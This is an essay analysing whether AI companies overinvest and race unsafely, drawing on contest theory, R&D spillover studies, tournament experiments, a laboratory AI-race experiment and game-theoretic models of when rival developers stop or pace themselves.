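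Some executives see overspending, usually by other companies. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was worried about the world's plans but not his own company's. Amodei said that some unnamed rivals were "YOLOing", or taking huge risks without understanding them. In December 2025 he had also said that competition pressured all the companies, including his own, to push ahead. These remarks are weak evidence, since executives have to defend their budgets to investors and can gain from criticizing competitors.

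Investors have less reason to defend the spending. In a November 2026 Bank of America survey, a record net 38% of fund managers said companies were overinvesting in AI, and just over half expected at least one of the largest infrastructure providers to announce a spending cut within six months (Stringham, 2026, *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it*). The investment bank Jefferies is gloomier still. It thinks the boom will most likely destroy a massive amount of American capital (Shontell, 2026, *Alphabet's chief investment officer responds to Jefferies warning*).

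But a fund that owns shares in all four companies gains nothing when one takes business from another, so it would want them to spend at their joint optimum. Even if all four spent at the equilibrium level for a $973 billion prize, their spending would total $730 billion, and a fund manager could fairly call that overinvestment.

### Looking for signs of overbidding

One sign of overbidding would be a company raising its budget after a rival's announcement, without any news about demand. All four companies raised their 2026 forecasts between January and July, by $10 billion to $35 billion each. But demand was also rising. In the third quarter, Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled from a year earlier, and revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew by 48%. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said the company still had more demand than it could supply.

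The companies also didn't all change their spending forecasts in the same direction in October. Amazon and Alphabet kept theirs unchanged, Meta raised the lower end of its range by $5 billion, and Microsoft cut $5 billion because of delays in capacity it was getting from other companies. Quarterly forecasts are too infrequent for a good test, because several rivals report within days of each other and learn about the same market. A better test would compare a company's internal budgets and its customers' orders just before and just after a rival's announcement.

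Even that test could miss overbidding. In the four-firm lottery contest, a company that cares only about money and is at the equilibrium should cut its own spending by about 33 cents if its rivals together spend an extra dollar. If all four overbid because of joy of winning, which works like a larger prize, each should make the same cut. Matching a rival's increase would suggest imitation or a contest with different rules, but a company that consistently spent 72% too much might still react to its rivals normally.

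Projects that continue at an expected loss would be stronger evidence. Several companies are now spending more cash than they take in. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year. Alphabet's was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter, and Meta's was minus $2.1 billion.

However, a company can have negative cash flow while expecting its investments to be profitable. Suppose a data center costs 100 and then earns 25 a year for six years, for a total of 150. A company that increased its spending on such data centers by 84% every year would have negative cash flow for as long as it kept growing at that rate. Changes in profit can also be misleading. Meta (2026) reported a 37% fall in operating income for the third quarter, but according to Gerut's figures, operating income would have risen without a $10 billion legal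 settlement.

Meta also acknowledges that its Muse model needs a lot of computing power to run, but it expects to make the model at least ten times as cost-efficient within a year and eventually highly profitable. If Meta kept spending after abandoning that forecast, it would look more like a contestant who won't quit. Even then, going ahead at an expected loss can be rational in Tan's model for a company that expects to lose more if a rival goes first.

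The best evidence would be firms' internal forecasts, especially of what additional investment would achieve. If four firms spend $182.5 billion each, an extra $10 billion raises one firm's chance of winning from 25% to about 26%. That increase is worth $9.9 billion if the prize is $973 billion, but only $5.7 billion if the prize is $566 billion. A board that approved the extra $10 billion after seeing a forecast of a $566 billion prize would be overbidding.

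Little is public about such forecasts. Dina (2026), in *Zuckerberg admits Meta spent $200B on AI without knowing it would work*, reports that Meta committed up to $200 billion to AI infrastructure before anyone could tell Zuckerberg that it would succeed. Its chief financial officer warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms", according to Witman (2026), in *A 44-minute call and a memo*. Both reports describe uncertainty, but an uncertain investment can still be a good one. A $200 billion project with a 40% chance of returning $600 billion gains $40 billion on average, while one with a 25% chance loses $50 billion. Forecasts can also contain the bias they are supposed to reveal, if executives who want to win ask for optimistic numbers.

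### Private waste and social waste

If evidence did show that the companies were spending above the equilibrium, they would be wasting their shareholders' money, but society might still benefit. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, made this distinction in November 2025 when he compared AI to the biotechnology boom of the 1990s. He said that investors as a group lost money in that boom, but that it produced a couple of life-saving drugs.

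Economists distinguish several effects of research on people outside the firm that pays for it. Business stealing means that part of the winner's gain is profit that a rival would otherwise have earned. Firms also duplicate research, as when two labs each pay to discover the same training method, although society needs it discovered only once. Both effects push firms toward spending too much. But customers may value a better product at more than its price, and knowledge spillovers may help other firms. The firm that pays for the research doesn't receive these benefits, which pushes it toward spending too little.

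Estimates for the wider economy suggest that the benefits to others are larger. *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (Doraszelski, 2008) cites Mansfield and co-authors' case studies of 17 industrial innovations, which found a median annual return of 56% to society and 25% to the firms. *Measuring the Social Return to R&D* (Jones and Williams, 1998) estimated that the best level of US research spending was at least two to four times the actual level.

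Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separately estimated how much a firm gains from the research of firms with similar technology (spillovers) and how much it loses from the research of competitors (business stealing). They could separate the two effects because some firms with similar technology sell different products, and some competitors use different technology. The gains were larger, and the return to society was at least twice the return to the firm doing the research. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019) updated this work in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* and estimated that the return to society was about four times the return to the firm.

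These averages may not hold for AI. Most of the $730 billion is for buildings and equipment, and a rival learns much less from another company's data center than from its published research. Companies racing to build similar general-purpose systems may also steal more business from one another and duplicate more work than the average firm. Doraszelski notes that some patent races are also socially wasteful, such as when firms collect large numbers of patents to keep others out.

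### When the loser also gains

Doraszelski shows that overinvestment in a race can depend on the winner taking everything. In his model, two identical firms look for the same discovery. Each firm's chance of making it in the next moment is proportional to its effort, and the cost of effort rises with its square. Neither firm makes mistakes or enjoys winning for its own sake. He compares the effort they choose separately with the effort that would maximize their joint value:

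| Payoff to winner | Payoff to loser | Effort chosen separately | Jointly best effort | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.085 | 95% too high |
| 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.073 | 0.129 | 44% too low |

Each firm's effort harms the other when the loser gets nothing, because it makes the other firm more likely to lose. But if the loser can copy the discovery immediately and at no cost, either firm's effort helps both, so each has a reason to wait for the other to do the work.

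Firms do too much research for their joint good if the loser's payoff is below a certain share of the winner's, and too little if it is above that share. At the threshold, a firm would be equally well off whether its rival made the discovery or the race continued. With Doraszelski's numbers, the threshold is about 52% of the winner's payoff.

The cloud market does not look winner-take-all now, since Google Cloud and Azure are both growing quickly and Amazon expects its cloud business to grow by more than 40% in each of the next two years. That makes severe business stealing less likely. But the companies may be spending partly to win a later prize that would be much harder to share, such as being first to build superintelligence.

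The joint optimum leaves out the discovery's value to customers and everyone else. In the winner-take-all case, rational effort is best for society if the discovery is worth about 3.1 times as much to society as to the winner. If it is worth more, firms do too little research even in a winner-take-all race.

Overbidding could then move spending closer to the social optimum. In the earlier example based on Guerra and colleagues' model, two firms compete for a private prize of 120 and may both fail. They spend a total of 45 in equilibrium, and an overbidding rate of 72% would raise this to 77. Whether the increase helps depends on the value of success to society:

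| Value of success to society | Best total spending | Net benefit at equilibrium | Net benefit with 72% overbidding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 15 | −5 | −27 |
| 180 | 45 | 45 | 36 |
| 320 | 75 | 115 | 125 |

When success is worth 320, overbidding brings the firms' total spending almost exactly to the best level. The firms themselves are still worse off, since each expects to make 7.5 in equilibrium but loses about 0.8 when both overbid.

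Harm to other people reduces the value of success to society. If success brings benefits of 320 but causes expected harm of 140, it is worth 180 to society. The extra spending that would have raised the net benefit by 10 without the harm then lowers it by about 9. For AI, the expected harm includes some risk of catastrophe, so evidence that research usually benefits society is not enough to show that a faster race would benefit it.

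## Working out whether stronger competitive motives reduce safety

A developer can spend too much without being reckless. Suppose a company spends 20 of its budget of 100 on safety, and its leaders add another 50 because they badly want to win. If all the extra money goes to capability research, safety's share of the budget falls from 20% to 13%. If they divide it in the old proportions, safety spending rises by 50%. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, larger budgets can make AGI safer when there are few firms.

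Subjects in contest experiments could spend money only on a better chance of winning, so these experiments cannot show how a company would divide its money between capability and safety. Evidence about safety has to come from models and experiments in which people choose how much risk to take.

### Enmity in a race between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman; technical report 2013, journal article 2016) presents an early formal model of this choice. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

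Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. When e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one in which the teams know nobody's capability, including their own. In equilibrium, all n teams choose the same level of safety and each wins one time in n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Beating a rival to a safe AI is worth e, and the AI is safe with probability s, so the team gains εse/µ. But it would have won one time in n anyway, and those victories are now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The gain equals the cost when

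s = µ/(en)

If µ/(en) is more than 1, where e is enmity and n is the number of teams, the teams choose complete safety, so a small increase in enmity has no effect when µ is well above en. Otherwise, doubling either enmity or the number of teams halves safety. A larger µ makes the race safer because teams then differ so much in capability that skimping on precautions rarely changes the winner.

The risk also depends on what the teams know. With four teams and a µ of 1, so that the largest possible gap in capability equals the advantage from dropping every precaution, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

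| Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 54% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 68% | 61% |
| 1 | 75% | 80% | 80% |

Enmity increases the risk in every column. Knowledge is dangerous because some teams learn from it that they need to take risks. A team that knows its capability is low has to cut precautions to have a chance of winning, and a leader that knows its lead is small can't be careful without risking that lead.

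The model doesn't include budgets, so a team with a stronger desire to win can act on it only by being less safe. The link between competitive motives and danger is therefore an assumption of the model, not a finding. If every team spent more and raised its capability by the same amount, neither the winner nor the risk would change.

### From laboratory motives to a value for enmity

A team can have some enmity without ill will, for example if it cares only about money and would lose customers to a successful rival. The value of e is the team's loss from a rival's success divided by its loss from a disaster, with both losses measured relative to the team's own success.

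Suppose that two teams are racing, and each would get 100 from its own success, 60 from the other's success and −100 from a disaster. Enmity is then 40/200, or 0.2. Joy of winning and spite would both raise it. The table gives the results when µ is 0.3 and neither team knows any capabilities:

| Motive | Overbidding in a two-player lottery contest for the same stakes | Enmity | Probability of disaster |
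|---|---|---|---|
| Money only | None | 0.20 | 25% |
| Winning is worth an extra 20 | 50% | 0.27 | 45% |
| Each team subtracts half its rival's payoff from its own | 50% | 0.50 | 70% |

(The second row assumes that nobody enjoys a victory that ends in disaster.)

Both motives produce the same overbidding, but spite is much more dangerous. It makes a rival's victory more painful, and it makes a disaster less painful because the rival suffers too. If the teams subtracted more than 80% of each other's payoffs from their own, they would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that enmity could be this strong but leave the case out of their model.

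Even an accurate overbidding rate is therefore not enough to calculate enmity. Researchers would also have to know how much of the overbidding came from each motive and how much from mistakes.

No experiment has produced a usable value for e. Participants in Sheremeta's zero-prize contest valued a win at just over a dollar, but nobody knows how that figure would change in a race for billions. Enmity also depends on how bad a disaster would be. A student who would give up a dollar to beat a stranger might take no comfort in a catastrophe that hurt them both, and the contests had no disasters to test this.

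### Gambling by those who are behind

In some tournament experiments, subjects choose how much risk to take instead of how much to spend. A follower can have a good reason to gamble, because even a bad gamble improves the odds of winning if the safe choice leads to certain defeat.

The leader may have a reason to gamble too. Suppose that one player is 10 points ahead, and each can either stand still or gamble, with equal chances of gaining or losing 20 points. If only the follower gambles, the leader loses half the time. If both gamble and their results are independent, the leader loses a quarter of the time. If their results always match, as they might for two developers who bet on the same technique, the leader never loses. A leader who is more than 20 points ahead can guarantee a win by standing still.

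In *Risk-taking tournaments*, Nieken and Sliwka (2010) analyzed a two-person tournament of this type and ran it in the laboratory. They show that the rational amount of risk depends on the size of the lead and on how closely the risky outcomes move together. Their subjects mostly behaved as the theory predicted.

In *Myopic risk-taking in tournaments*, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2012) gave 280 students in Norway 100 units of experimental money in each of nine rounds. Students could invest any part of it in a lottery with a one-third chance of paying 2.5 times the investment. Otherwise, they lost what they had invested. Some students kept what they earned. Others competed in groups of three, where whoever had the most money after nine rounds won 600 kroner, a little over $100. Some students chose how much to invest and saw the results every round, while others did so every three rounds.

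| New choices and results | Average investment when students kept their earnings | Average investment in the tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Every round | 49.2 | 59.9 |
| Every three rounds | 59.1 | 54.7 |

Competition raised risk-taking by 22% when students saw results every round, but not when they saw them less often. The evidence that frequent results increase risk-taking within a tournament is weaker. In the published version, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2014) describe this increase only as a tendency.

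Position mattered more. In the tournament with results every round, leaders invested 47.2 on average and followers 68.2. The direction of this difference is rational, because a follower may do best by betting more than the leader, but a leader never does best by betting more than the followers. Eriksen and Kvaløy did not calculate how large the difference should have been, so it isn't evidence of excessive risk-taking. They suggest that some students disliked trailing for its own sake, but did not measure this separately.

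Tournaments also encourage more risk when fewer people can win. *Risk-taking in tournaments* (Schedlinsky, Sommer and Wöhrmann, 2016) found this by varying the proportion of winners. Taking more risk can be rational here too, since an average performance is less likely to win when there are fewer prizes.

Results from finance professionals are harder to explain by money alone. Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018), in *Rankings and Risk‐Taking in the Finance Industry*, ran investment experiments with 657 professionals and 432 students. Professionals who were behind took more risk under tournament incentives, and also when they were ranked without a tournament. Students responded only to tournament incentives. The ranking effect appeared whether the researchers described the task as an investment or in abstract terms. If AI executives resemble these professionals, student experiments may understate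 how much risk people will take to avoid a low rank.

However, the tournaments did not make students choose between winning and safety. Students who came second or third got only a participation fee, so a student who loved winning and a student who wanted the prize money had the same reason to gamble. In an AI race, taking risks can destroy what the winner hoped to gain. A stronger desire to win could then change how much risk a developer takes, but these experiments can't show by how much.

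### Gambles that lower the chance of winning

In *No guts, no glory*, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015) designed a tournament in which gambling is never the best choice. In each of 15 rounds, students started with 100 tokens and could bet any number of them on a lottery with a 20% chance of winning. The student with the most tokens at the end of the round won a cash prize, with ties broken at random.

The best bet is zero. Someone who bets nothing against three rivals who all bet something wins the prize unless at least one rival wins the lottery. All three rivals lose about 51% of the time, which is far better than a 20% chance of winning the lottery. If the rivals also bet nothing, each player has a 25% chance of the prize, which is still better than 20%. The 192 students nevertheless bet heavily:

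| Players in the group | Told the winner's total? | Lottery pays | Average bet | Bets of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 4 times the bet | 17.8 | 63% |
| 4 | No | 4 times the bet | 36.7 | 28% |
| 4 | Yes | 4 times the bet | 50.5 | 20% |
| 4 | Yes | 10 times the bet | 52.1 | 18% |

This is the clearest case of people taking more risk than the equilibrium predicts, because no attitude to risk can justify it. Raising the lottery's payout made almost no difference, which suggests students were trying to win the tournament and had not confused it with the lottery. Eriksen and Kvaløy suggest that people follow a rule of thumb that winners take risks.

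More rivals and news about winners both increased betting. The news may have misled students, since it showed them winners' large totals but not the losses of those whose gambles had failed. Students also tended to bet more after a previous winner had finished with a larger total. In the third version in the table, students who never bet zero raised their average bet from 67 in the first five rounds to 81 in the last five.

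Confusion could still explain much of the betting. Students who chose at random would have bet 50 on average, almost exactly the average bet in groups of four when students knew the winner's total. The best choice is also easier to see with one rival, because a student who bets nothing wins 80% of the time against a rival who gambles. The larger bets in groups of four might therefore have come from the problem being harder, not from a stronger desire to win.

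### A laboratory AI race

A more recent experiment had people choose directly between speed and safety. It was developed from a model in *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), in which a developer can skip precautions to work faster but risks a disaster that destroys its gains.

Suppose that unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast and that the final prize is much larger than any earnings along the way. Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if the risk of disaster is above 33%, because the expected loss then outweighs the extra speed. But an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe one, so if developers copy whoever is most successful, unsafe behavior spreads whenever the risk is below 78%. Between 33% and 78%, both developers end up worse off than if both had been safe.

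Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online to play a related game and analyzed the choices of 338 of them. Participants played in pairs, each in the role of a company in a technological race. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time:

| Choice | Steps forward | Payoff if the rival chooses Safe | Payoff if the rival chooses Unsafe |
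|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. The player with the most steps won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

Only a player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six rounds out of nine faced a 40% risk. After every round, each player saw the other's choices, earnings, progress and accumulated risk.

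Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and people's attitudes to risk, measured by a separate choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group. Those who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe.

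The researchers added the 10% group after seeing that behavior did not match their original model. This group chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time, significantly more often than either other group. But the researchers recruited the three groups at different times, and 69% of the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. After adjusting for nationality, sex, age and attitudes to risk, the differences in behavior were no longer statistically significant. Even a large change in the personal consequences of recklessness therefore had little clear effect on behavior.

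### Copying the rival and falling behind

With both predictions unsupported, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the 2,888 choices made after the first round. These analyses were exploratory, which makes a chance finding more likely. Their fullest regression gives the following coefficients, where a positive number means that Unsafe was more likely:

| Predictor | Coefficient | Standard error |
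|---|---|---|
| Rival chose Unsafe in the previous round | 0.607 | 0.192 |
| Participant chose Unsafe in the previous round | −0.193 | 0.192 |
| Each step ahead of the rival | −0.296 | 0.149 |
| Each step ahead, additional effect if the participant chose Unsafe in the previous round | 0.466 | 0.182 |
| Participant chose Unsafe in the first round | 0.217 | 0.116 |

(The regression also includes other combinations of these predictors. The first coefficient applies if the participant's own previous choice was Safe, and the third applies if both players' previous choices were Safe.)

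The strongest pattern was copying, with a coefficient of 0.607. This multiplies the odds of choosing Unsafe by 1.8, which would raise a probability of 50% to 65%. Choosing Unsafe in the first round also predicted more Unsafe choices later, although this link was not statistically significant at the 5% level in this regression.

Copying may be weaker than this regression suggests. In another analysis, which allowed some pairs to be generally more reckless than others, the coefficient on the rival's previous choice fell to 0.282 and was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). Some pairs could be more reckless because two reckless people were matched by chance, or because of earlier copying.

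The evidence about falling behind is also mixed, despite the paper's title. After both players had chosen Safe, each extra step ahead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by 26%, so people who were behind took more risk. After both had chosen Unsafe, each extra step ahead was associated with about 23% higher odds (the relevant coefficients add up to about 0.2). In a simpler regression that gave position the same effect in every situation, people who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, but the effect was not statistically significant.

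The effect of position is hard to interpret in this race because players can get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than their rival. Leaders are therefore people who have already taken more risks, and they may continue out of habit or temperament. An experimenter could isolate the effect of falling behind by giving randomly chosen players a head start.

### Observed risk and equilibrium risk

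To find out what rational players would do, Fernández Domingos and Han solved a reduced version of the game with four strategies. A player can always choose Safe, always choose Unsafe, start with Safe and then copy the rival's previous choice, or start with Unsafe and then copy. The equilibrium depends on the maximum risk:

| Maximum risk | Expected earnings if both always choose Safe | Expected earnings if both always choose Unsafe | Unsafe choices in equilibrium | Unsafe choices observed |
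|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 100% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 100% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 0% | 56.4% |

(Earnings are per player.)

Participants chose Unsafe less often than the equilibrium predicts in the first two groups and more often in the third. With a maximum risk of 10%, Unsafe development is also better for the pair, so players who cautiously choose Safe give up expected earnings. With a maximum risk of 60%, the pair would more than double their expected earnings if both chose Safe, but rational players still choose Unsafe.

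Players choose Unsafe because doing so even once against a safe rival is very profitable. In a nine-round race against someone who always chooses Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe once wins by half a step. With a maximum risk of 60%, that player has a 6.7% chance of a setback and expects to earn 103 instead of 59. Once both players are choosing Unsafe, neither gains by being more cautious. A player who starts with Safe and then copies an Unsafe rival stays half a step behind, loses the prize and earns 16.6, compared with 27.2 for choosing Unsafe from the start.

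With a maximum risk of 90%, matching an Unsafe rival throughout is worth only 6.8. Finishing half a step behind is then better, because the loser cannot suffer a setback. In equilibrium, both players start with Safe and copy each other, so neither ever chooses Unsafe.

Neither of the last two predictions is very robust. At a maximum risk of 60%, a player who starts with Unsafe and then copies a rival who starts with Safe and also copies can expect a payoff of about 62, compared with 59 for choosing Safe throughout. A slightly higher maximum risk would reverse this and make mutual safety an equilibrium too. At a maximum risk of 90%, safe play is an equilibrium only because the reduced game has so few strategies. Against the same rival, a player who chose Unsafe only in the fifth round, when the race might end, could expect about 61, which is more than from choosing Safe throughout. Some Unsafe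 choices in the 90% group could therefore have been rational attempts to win at the last moment.

Mistakes would also produce this pattern, because they can only pull people away from an equilibrium of 100% or 0%. Someone who tossed a coin would choose Unsafe half the time, and all three groups' rates were within 14 percentage points of that. The researchers' model, in which players copy successful strategies, also fit best when players responded weakly to money. In the fitted version, a player comparing two strategies would adopt the one worth 50 units more only 62% of the time. The high rate of Unsafe choices in the 90% group is therefore weak evidence that a desire to win made people reckless.

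### Private risk and constant rivalry

In the experiment, a setback hurt only the person who had taken the risk, whereas in the model by Armstrong and colleagues a disaster hurts every team. This difference could have made participants either more or less careful than labs would be. Participants bore all the losses from their own recklessness, so they had more reason to be careful than a lab that shares the damage with others. But they might have been more cautious with their own £2 if their rival would also have lost money in a setback.

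Safe play is an equilibrium in the 90% group because a player can let a reckless rival win and still keep a small, certain income. Shared risk would also remove that option, since a developer that lets a reckless rival build a dangerous AI system could still be harmed by it.

The experiment also doesn't show that rivalry caused the Unsafe choices, because every participant had a rival and every race had the same prize. Some participants may have chosen Unsafe because it paid more in each round, whoever won the race, or because they found the rules confusing.

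Fernández Domingos and Han also did not measure joy of winning or spite. Joy of winning could have mattered, because a winner who suffered a setback lost the money but had still finished first. To measure enmity, an experimenter could pay both players the same amount whoever won, remove the extra pay for Unsafe rounds, and let a setback wipe out both players' earnings. Players would then have no financial reason to hurry, so if they understood the rules and still gave up safety for speed, the amount of safety they gave up would indicate how much they cared about beating their rival.

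## Allowing for fear of a rival who will not stop

A developer determined to win can also change how its rivals behave. In the lottery contest, it usually gives rational rivals a reason to spend less. In a race that endangers everyone, it can have the opposite effect. A company that would gladly stop if its rivals did may keep going because it fears that one of them never will. If it stopped alone, it would lose customers without removing the danger.

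An average overbidding rate doesn't show how fear of a rival who will not stop affects other developers. Suppose one developer in ten would never stop and overspends by 100%, while the other nine are rational. The average excess is only 10%, but if nobody can tell which developer won't stop, the other nine may race too.

### Two firms that can see each other stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that advance their technology at the same speed until they choose to stop. A firm that stops cannot start again. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is advancing, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk depends on the more advanced firm's technology. Once both have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning profits.

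A firm that continues a little longer raises its future profit but risks losing all of it. If its rival has stopped, the firm should continue as long as the growth rate of its profit exceeds the hazard, the rate at which disaster arrives.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two firms share a market. If their unit of time is a year, a firm's progress makes its product more valuable at a rate of 30% a year, and a one-year lead multiplies the ratio of its market share to its rival's by 2.7. The hazard starts at 20% a year and grows at a rate of 40% a year. When the firms are level, a firm that advances alone increases its profit at a rate of 80% a year, of which 50 percentage points come from taking market share from its rival. If both advance, their shares stay equal and each firm's profit grows at only 30% a year.

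| Outcome | Hazard when the leader stops | Years until it stops | Probability of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop when it is jointly best | 30% a year | 1.0 | 22% |
| Lower limit in equilibrium | 43% a year | 1.9 | 44% |
| Upper limit in equilibrium | 80% a year | 3.5 | 78% |

Fudenberg and Koh prove that the more advanced firm always stops between the two equilibrium limits. The lower limit is where a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress, and the upper limit is where it would stop even if it kept wrongly believing that its rival was about to stop.

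The race cannot pass the upper limit because, at that point, neither firm wants to continue alone. If one stops, the other sees it and stops too, so either firm can end the race by stopping first. This argument depends on perfect observation and on common knowledge of rationality, meaning that both firms are rational, both know this, both know that the other knows it, and so on.

The upper limit also depends on the danger ending when the firms stop. If the technology they have already built stays dangerous, stopping only keeps the hazard from rising further. In an extension of the model that allows for this, a firm gains from going further whenever its profit growth rate exceeds the growth of the hazard divided by the sum of the hazard and the discount rate. In the example, that ratio is always below 40%, while a firm that is level with its rival can increase its profit at a rate of 80%.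 Such a firm would always gain from going a little further, so there is no longer an upper limit.

### When news of a stop arrives late

Suppose instead that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. Until the firm learns of it, its rival falls behind and is still exposed to the danger.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a more dangerous technology. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 50% a year, and its rival's progress lowers it at 25% a year. The discount rate is 10%, and the hazard is constant at 100% a year, so a disaster arrives after one year on average. If both firms stop immediately, each expects to earn 10 times its current annual profit. If both race forever, each expects 1.2 times its current annual profit, but a firm that stops while its rival races forever expects only 0.7 times.

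Both firms stop at once if each can immediately see when the other stops. If they find out only after a delay, racing forever can become self-enforcing, because each firm expects that if it stopped, the other would keep going for too long. On these numbers, that happens only if the average delay is more than 15 years, or about seven years with a hazard of 60% a year. So if rivals could discover a pause within months, delayed detection alone would be a poor explanation for an endless AI race.

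Shorter delays still cause some overshooting, since each firm would like the other to stop first. With an average delay of one month, the firm that stops second earns about 0.5 years' profit more than the firm that stops first. But every month that both hold out costs each of them about 0.6 years' profit, so they should not hold out for long. Fudenberg and Koh show that, once news travels fast enough, the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

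### A rival who might never stop

The results change more when the firms doubt each other's rationality. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm is either rational or a "crazy type" that never stops, and that neither knows the other's type. Trust is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational.

There are three zones of trust. In the lowest, no rational firm stops in any equilibrium, so a disaster is certain. In the middle zone, two rational firms have one equilibrium in which they both stop immediately and another in which they race forever. Neither firm would stop first if it expected the other to wait for news. In the highest zone, trust is strong enough to make stopping first worthwhile if the rival would otherwise keep racing. Two rational firms may still race forever, but this becomes less likely as trust increases.

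For the dangerous technology above, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give these boundaries:

| Average delay before news of a stop | Disaster is certain if trust is below | Stopping first can pay if trust is above |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 6.9% | 30% |
| 2 years | 8.7% | 17% |
| 1 year | 11% | 11% |
| 6 months | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| 1 month | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| None | 4.7% | 4.7% |

(The middle zone disappears when the delay is about 13 months or less.)

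Faster news can therefore make things worse. If trust is 8%, two rational firms can agree to stop on the same day when news is delayed by four years. They can't when the delay is two years, and every equilibrium then ends in disaster.

This happens because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped. If the rival never stops, waiting saves a firm from falling behind, which is worth about 0.4 years' profit. If the rival does stop, waiting prolongs the danger, which costs 5.9 years' profit with a four-year delay but only 4.5 with a two-year delay, because proof arrives sooner. At 8% trust, the shorter delay cuts the expected cost of waiting from 0.47 to 0.36 years' profit, below the expected benefit of 0.40, so both firms wait and neither ever gets proof that the other has stopped.

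If firms learn much sooner that a rival has stopped, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a rational rival will soon follow. With a delay of one month and trust of 8%, the probability that two rational firms race forever is at most 40%. But if trust is below 4.7%, no amount of transparency helps.

These boundaries are low because racing in the example is so dangerous that even a small chance of ending it is valuable. With a hazard of 60% a year and a one-year delay, a firm needs 25% trust instead of 11%. Even then, it could believe that its rival will probably race forever and still stop first. So a few stubborn competitors would not be enough to make two such firms race.

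Doubt could matter more with several rivals, because all of them have to stop. If a company thinks each of three rivals is 60% likely to be willing to stop, independently of the others, the chance that all three are willing is about 22%. Fudenberg and Koh's analysis of trust covers only two firms, so it doesn't show how four firms would respond.

In other models, a small doubt about the rival can be enough to make both sides arm. *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2021) cites one by Baliga and Sjöström in which two sides decide whether to arm without knowing the other's cost of arming. Suppose that being unarmed against an armed rival costs 10, being armed against an unarmed one gains 1, and each side's cost of arming is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. One side in ten has a cost below 1 and arms whatever the other does. That 10% chance of facing an armed rival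 makes arming worthwhile at any cost up to 1.9. So 19% of sides arm, which raises the limit to 2.7, and so on until everyone arms. The spiral is sensitive to the stakes. If being unarmed against an armed rival costs 8 instead of 10, it stops when a third of sides arm.

### Hidden capabilities and deployment lags

Fudenberg and Koh's second paper on the subject, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, models firms that can slow down, pause and start again. Safety research advances steadily but more slowly than the firms can, and there is danger only if the more advanced firm gets ahead of it. The firms can therefore race, or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety research does.

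If the hazard is low, firms earn more by racing than by pacing, and they cannot sustain pacing. If the hazard is high enough, it is no longer an equilibrium for both firms to race whatever the other does. In between, both racing and pacing are equilibria. In one example in this middle range, two firms that are level would each earn 16% more if both paced forever than if both raced forever. But if one firm is ahead and its rival always races, the leader earns 1.5% less by slowing down until the rival catches up than by racing throughout.

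Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. A company can use a new model internally for months before releasing it, so Fudenberg and Koh consider a version in which rivals see a firm's progress only after a deployment lag. In this version, capabilities also produce profit and danger only once deployed. A firm that breaks the pace can build a lead before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead when the rival starts racing too.

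The longest lag that still allows pacing depends on the hazard. Suppose a firm's own progress at top speed raises its profit at a rate of 15% a year, while its rival's progress at top speed lowers that profit at a rate of 10% a year. Suppose also that the discount rate is 10% and safety advances at half the firms' top speed.

| Hazard when capabilities are ahead of safety | Longest lag that allows pacing |
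|---|---|
| Below 2.5% a year | None |
| 2.6% a year | 3 months |
| 3% a year | 16 months |
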